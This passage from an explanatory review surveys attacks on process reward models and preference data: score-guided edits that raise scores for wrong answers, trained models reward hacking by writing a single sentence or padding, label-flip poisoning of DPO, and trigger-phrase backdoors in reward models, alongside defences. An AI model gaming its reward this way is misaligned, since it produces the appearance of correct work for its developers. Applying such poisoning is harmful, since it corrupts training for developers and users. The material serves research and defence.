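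An attacker can manipulate a PRM using only its scores, without access to its weights. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) started with correct solutions to school-level word problems and used the PRM's scores to search automatically for edits that made the final answer wrong but raised the score. On 107 problems, they found 44 such edits against Qwen when a solution's score was the average of its step scores, and the largest increase was 0.294. They found one when the solution's score was its lowest step score. A control experiment showed that padding caused the increases, as the formula predicts, even when the padding was not deceptive.

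The lowest-score rule did less well on harder problems. It allowed 19 successful edits, compared with 41 under the average, though none raised the score by more than 0.020. Hundreds of edits succeeded against a PRM from another developer, RLHFlow, under both rules, but the largest gain was 0.005. The rule and the PRM therefore have to be tested together.

### Training that finds the flaws by itself

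In the third tier of *Reward Under Attack*, which involves no attacker, Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on the 2024 AIME problems with the PRM's scores as its only reward. With the smaller Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem and then stop, which earned a perfect lowest score because the sentence contains no error.

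To find out what the Skywork PRM was rewarding, they had the trained model solve the 2025 problems and then rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics. The untrained model's solutions scored 0.246, the trained model's 0.641, and the rephrased ones 0.472. Rephrasing therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, which they attribute to style. The other 57% can hardly reflect better reasoning, since accuracy stayed close to zero.

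A model this small can solve very few AIME problems in any case. The experiment shows that the reward can rise without any gain in accuracy, but not how much damage the same training would do to a model that could already solve the problems. It also shows the limits of fixed edits. Rephrasing had barely affected the scores of ordinary solutions, but it cost the trained model's solutions a quarter of their score. (The fixed edits used the larger Skywork model, so the comparison is not exact.)

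Other researchers have seen similar failures. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that one language model learned to give empty or nonsensical answers that the PRM still rated highly, and that another learned to stop after a single step.

Cheng and colleagues trace much of the problem to the way reinforcement learning adds up rewards. In one of their examples, a solution begins with three steps that plan the work, followed by six that carry it out and contain errors. The PRM scores the planning highly and the wrong steps poorly. When the learner maximises the sum of the scores, it makes planning more likely and solving less likely, until it only plans. They replaced the sum of future rewards with the minimum, so that a solution is worth only as much as its worst step. To do this without rewriting the learning algorithm, they give each step's reward r a new weight:

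new reward = r · exp(−r/T) / (sum of exp(−r/T) over all steps)

As T approaches zero, only the lowest reward in the solution keeps any weight.

When Cheng and colleagues summed the step rewards, training collapsed almost at once. When they used the minimum instead, the model reasoned about as well as one trained on checked final answers and needed only 30% as many training steps. The minimum removes the incentive to pad, but a solution with fewer steps has fewer chances of a low score, and they also saw models reduce their answers to one step or none. Their best model got 10% of its rewards from checked final answers. Such checks are an independent source of true rewards, which defenders against reward poisoning also need and which is often available in mathematics.

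### Training the scorer against an opponent

A developer can also try to make the PRM itself harder to fool. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains it together with a second language model, the generator, which attacks it by rewriting correct steps. The generator earns +1 if the new step is wrong and the PRM accepts it, 0 if the PRM catches the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. The PRM earns +1 for every correct verdict and −1 for every wrong one. An automatic check determines whether the new step is correct by comparing it with a reference solution.

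Training alternates between the two models. Half of the PRM's training examples are correct steps, and the other half come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the PRM keeps detecting old errors. The generator's errors became subtler as training went on. On a dice problem, it first miscounted the odd faces and later took a plain average of probabilities where a weighted one was needed.

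Juneja and colleagues mainly measured how much the PRM helps other models solve problems. At each step, a language model proposed up to five continuations and the PRM guided the choice. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the best earlier PRM, but the scores in their main table, which cover four language models on five sets of problems, give an average gain of only 2.3. There was no gain on MATH500, which resembles the training problems, so the improvement came from the less familiar sets.

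The PRM also worked as a reward for training. A 12-billion-parameter language model improved from 76.8% to 86.8% on MATH500, compared with 80.0% when it learned from final answers alone. With the PRM, the model's accuracy rose as training continued, so it did not show the kind of hacking that Tiwari and colleagues observed, at least over this amount of training.

These gains in usefulness are little evidence of resistance to an attacker. Juneja and colleagues did not test the finished PRM on text optimised against it, or on padding. The PRM also kept missing errors in which a theorem was applied where its conditions do not hold, probably because the generator seldom produced them. The method requires more resources than training on a fixed set of examples, and the automatic check needs reference solutions.

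### What a collection of known failures can certify

Shihab and Afrin sorted their edits into a grid of 25 cells, by five kinds of edit and five sizes, and kept the most damaging edit in each cell. When they retrained the PRM on such a collection and attacked it again, the share of new problems with a successful attack fell from 15% to between 4% and 7%, and the largest gain fell from 0.333 to about 0.2. Retraining on randomly chosen attacks worked at least as well, so the variety of the collection did not cause the improvement. All the attacks used in the retraining were of one kind, padding, so the results don't show how well the retrained PRM would resist other kinds.

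It is tempting to read the share of repaired cells as a measure of safety. Shihab and Afrin tested this on an artificial grid of 576 cells in which they knew how bad the worst attack in every cell was. Whenever their search found a cell, they repaired it almost completely:

| Share of cells repaired | Worst remaining attack (1 = worst before repair) |
|---|---|
| 29% | 1.00 |
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
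| 96% | 0.62 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 |

Repairing 96% of the cells leaves at most 4% of them above the repaired level and limits the average damage. It does not limit the worst case, because the most dangerous attack may lie in a cell that the search missed, and an attacker needs only one attack that works. KataGo similarly lost to one kind of ring after its developers had trained it against another.

A guarantee for the worst case requires knowing how far any possible attack can be from one that the developer has tested. If the gain is at most e for every tested attack, and can change by at most L for each unit of distance between two attacks, then no attack can gain more than

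e + L · d

where d is the largest distance from any possible attack to the nearest tested one. Nobody knows L or d for attacks written in ordinary language. When Shihab and Afrin inserted rough values from their experiment, the limit was 0.48 unless they had tested all 25 cells. The worst attack in the collection they used for this calculation gained 0.294. They present the calculation as an illustration and not as a certificate.

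### Flipped labels in preference data

The remaining route is to corrupt the training data. Developers often ask people which of two answers to the same question they prefer. Developers can then train a reward model on these comparisons or use them for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model to favour the preferred answers without a separate reward model. People usually judge whole answers, so an attacker who flips their labels is not, strictly speaking, poisoning intermediate rewards.

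In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study an attacker who wants a particular target policy and can only reverse existing labels. They assume a log-linear policy, in which each answer has a list of known features and its probability depends on a weighted sum of them. Flipping one label then changes the slope of the training loss by a fixed vector,

v = β · (features of the preferred answer − features of the other answer)

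where β is a setting of DPO. This vector is the same whatever the model has learned so far, so the attacker can plan everything before training begins. Training ends where the slope is zero. The attacker therefore calculates the slope g that the clean data would give at the target policy, and looks for a set of labels whose vectors add up to −g.

This also sets a minimum number of labels that the attacker must flip. If every feature list has length at most 1, every vector has length at most 2β, so the attacker must flip at least ‖g‖/(2β) labels. With β = 1 and a slope of length 20, that is at least ten labels. If the available vectors are short or point in very different directions, even the best choice of labels may fail. Yang and colleagues give conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can succeed.

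The researchers tested the attack on real comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. With 50 comparisons, two search methods found the seven labels to flip, and the faster took about a seventh of a millisecond. With 401 comparisons, the attacker had to find ten labels, or 2.5% of the total, and did better when the comparisons were less alike. However, the researchers had built each target by choosing the flips first, so they knew a solution existed. The tests show that an attacker who knows the features can find a small attack if there is one, but not that seven or ten flips are enough to reach any target the attacker chooses. The researchers also trained only weights on fixed features, not a model that writes text.

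Attacks on full language models have needed similar shares of the data. *GREAT* (2025) cites earlier work in which poisoning 1% to 5% of the data was enough. Some of these attacks plant backdoors like those in control agents. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes how a few poisoned examples can teach a reward model to give false rewards when a trigger phrase appears. The language model then learns the trigger from the reward model.

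The same three researchers, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), later proposed a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. Flipping a label reverses the direction of its vector without changing its length. A defender can therefore rank all comparisons by how much damage a flip would do, without knowing which labels are false, and discard the top K or give them less weight.

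They tested this on 160,000 comparisons with 30% of the labels flipped, and measured how far the resulting policy was from one trained on clean data. When the attacker had flipped the most influential labels, discarding the most influential 30% reduced this distance from 0.155 to 0.018, but these were exactly the labels the attacker had flipped. Against a targeted attack, a standard penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point gave a distance of 0.130, and discarding comparisons as well reduced it only to 0.118.

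The guarantee holds only if K is at least the true number of flipped labels, which a defender will rarely know. A higher K discards more genuine comparisons, and when the attacker had flipped few labels, the defence could do more harm than the attack.
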